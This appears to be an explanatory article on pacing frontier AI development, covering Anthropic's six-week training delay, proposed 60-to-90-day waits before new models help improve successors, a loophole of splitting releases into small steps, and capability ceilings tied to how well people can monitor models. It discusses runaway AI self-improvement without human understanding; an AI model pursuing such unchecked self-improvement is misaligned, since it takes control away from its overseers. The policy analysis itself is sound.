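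The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Staff and AI systems can keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would have made research 6% faster, the company would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, but it shows how delaying a run by weeks can set research back by only days.

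Developers can also make progress without a new pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. A stronger objection, from a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), is that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would slow the research that the estimate assumes will continue. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's September pause probably set back progress more per day than Anthropic's delay, because it stopped evaluation as well as training.

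Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is talking about a company's lead over its competitors. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead in a six-week delay. A delay can set one company back and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, particularly if a competitor gets there first. It can also be worthwhile for reasons that the estimate doesn't measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its weights before it trains a more dangerous model, that model will be harder to steal, regardless of how the delay affects the schedule.

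### Waiting before a model can help

Amodei proposes that the law require a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the period. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which AI systems build their own successors, one after another, with no human intervention or understanding.

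*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimate the effect of such waits. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. The table shows how long each wait would postpone three milestones if developers kept to it throughout takeoff.

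| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would therefore slow it more than a single six-week delay to pretraining, because the wait affects every new model. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström calculated a rough upper limit on the total delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If there are six more models between the start of full self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it, and all progress halts during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days.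 Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

If research speed doubles every six months, a 60-day-old model works at about 80% of the speed of the newest one. If it doubles every month, the older model works at only 25%. A fixed wait therefore sacrifices little speed while progress is slow and much more once progress is fast, which is useful in a safeguard against a fast takeoff. With a strict 60-day wait, a takeoff shorter than 60 days would have to come entirely from models that existed when it began and from changes to their scaffolds.

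Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In Fermi's reactor, control rods absorbed neutrons, which lowered the multiplication factor. A waiting period is more like the delayed neutrons, since it makes each round longer without directly reducing the gain per round, so growth can continue but more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei hoped that pacing could give an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not. In their results, doubling the wait slightly less than doubles the delay, so gaining even one year would probably take a wait of about six months or more.

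A waiting period also needs careful wording. If it applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the one before, a developer could release eight models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and roughly double its AI's capability without waiting. In his estimates, Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to close it. Regulators would compare each version with the last model to complete its wait, so small steps would add up. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights, and staff could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that short tests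 miss, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a task takes a long time. This ties the length of the wait to the time that checking needs.

The proposal deliberately lets training continue during the wait. If each wait also held up the next version, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate while training was paused, and progress could jump when training resumed.

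Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would slow research by existing models as well as new ones, and that research is what makes the other delays so small.

### Slowing down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each gains an advantage by continuing, whatever the others do. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively.

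Amodei thinks that one company's example can still change what the others do. He describes job candidates who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice and told its competitors so, and says the competitors then took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, and points out that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Hiring is also a weak incentive compared with the lead a company would give up by waiting 90 days when its competitors don't.

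Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not others follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies. Without verification, a company that kept to an agreement could not know whether its competitors were doing the same.

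Competition with China makes it harder to limit AI development on purpose. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any such lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe, and estimates of takeoff speed can't settle that question.

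Some proposals would replace a speed limit with a ceiling that rises in steps. Kaplan describes a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. The pace of AI progress would then depend on how fast the methods of checking it improved. But a limit based on loss alone would have missed the whole difference between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

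OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), those limits would rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grew. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
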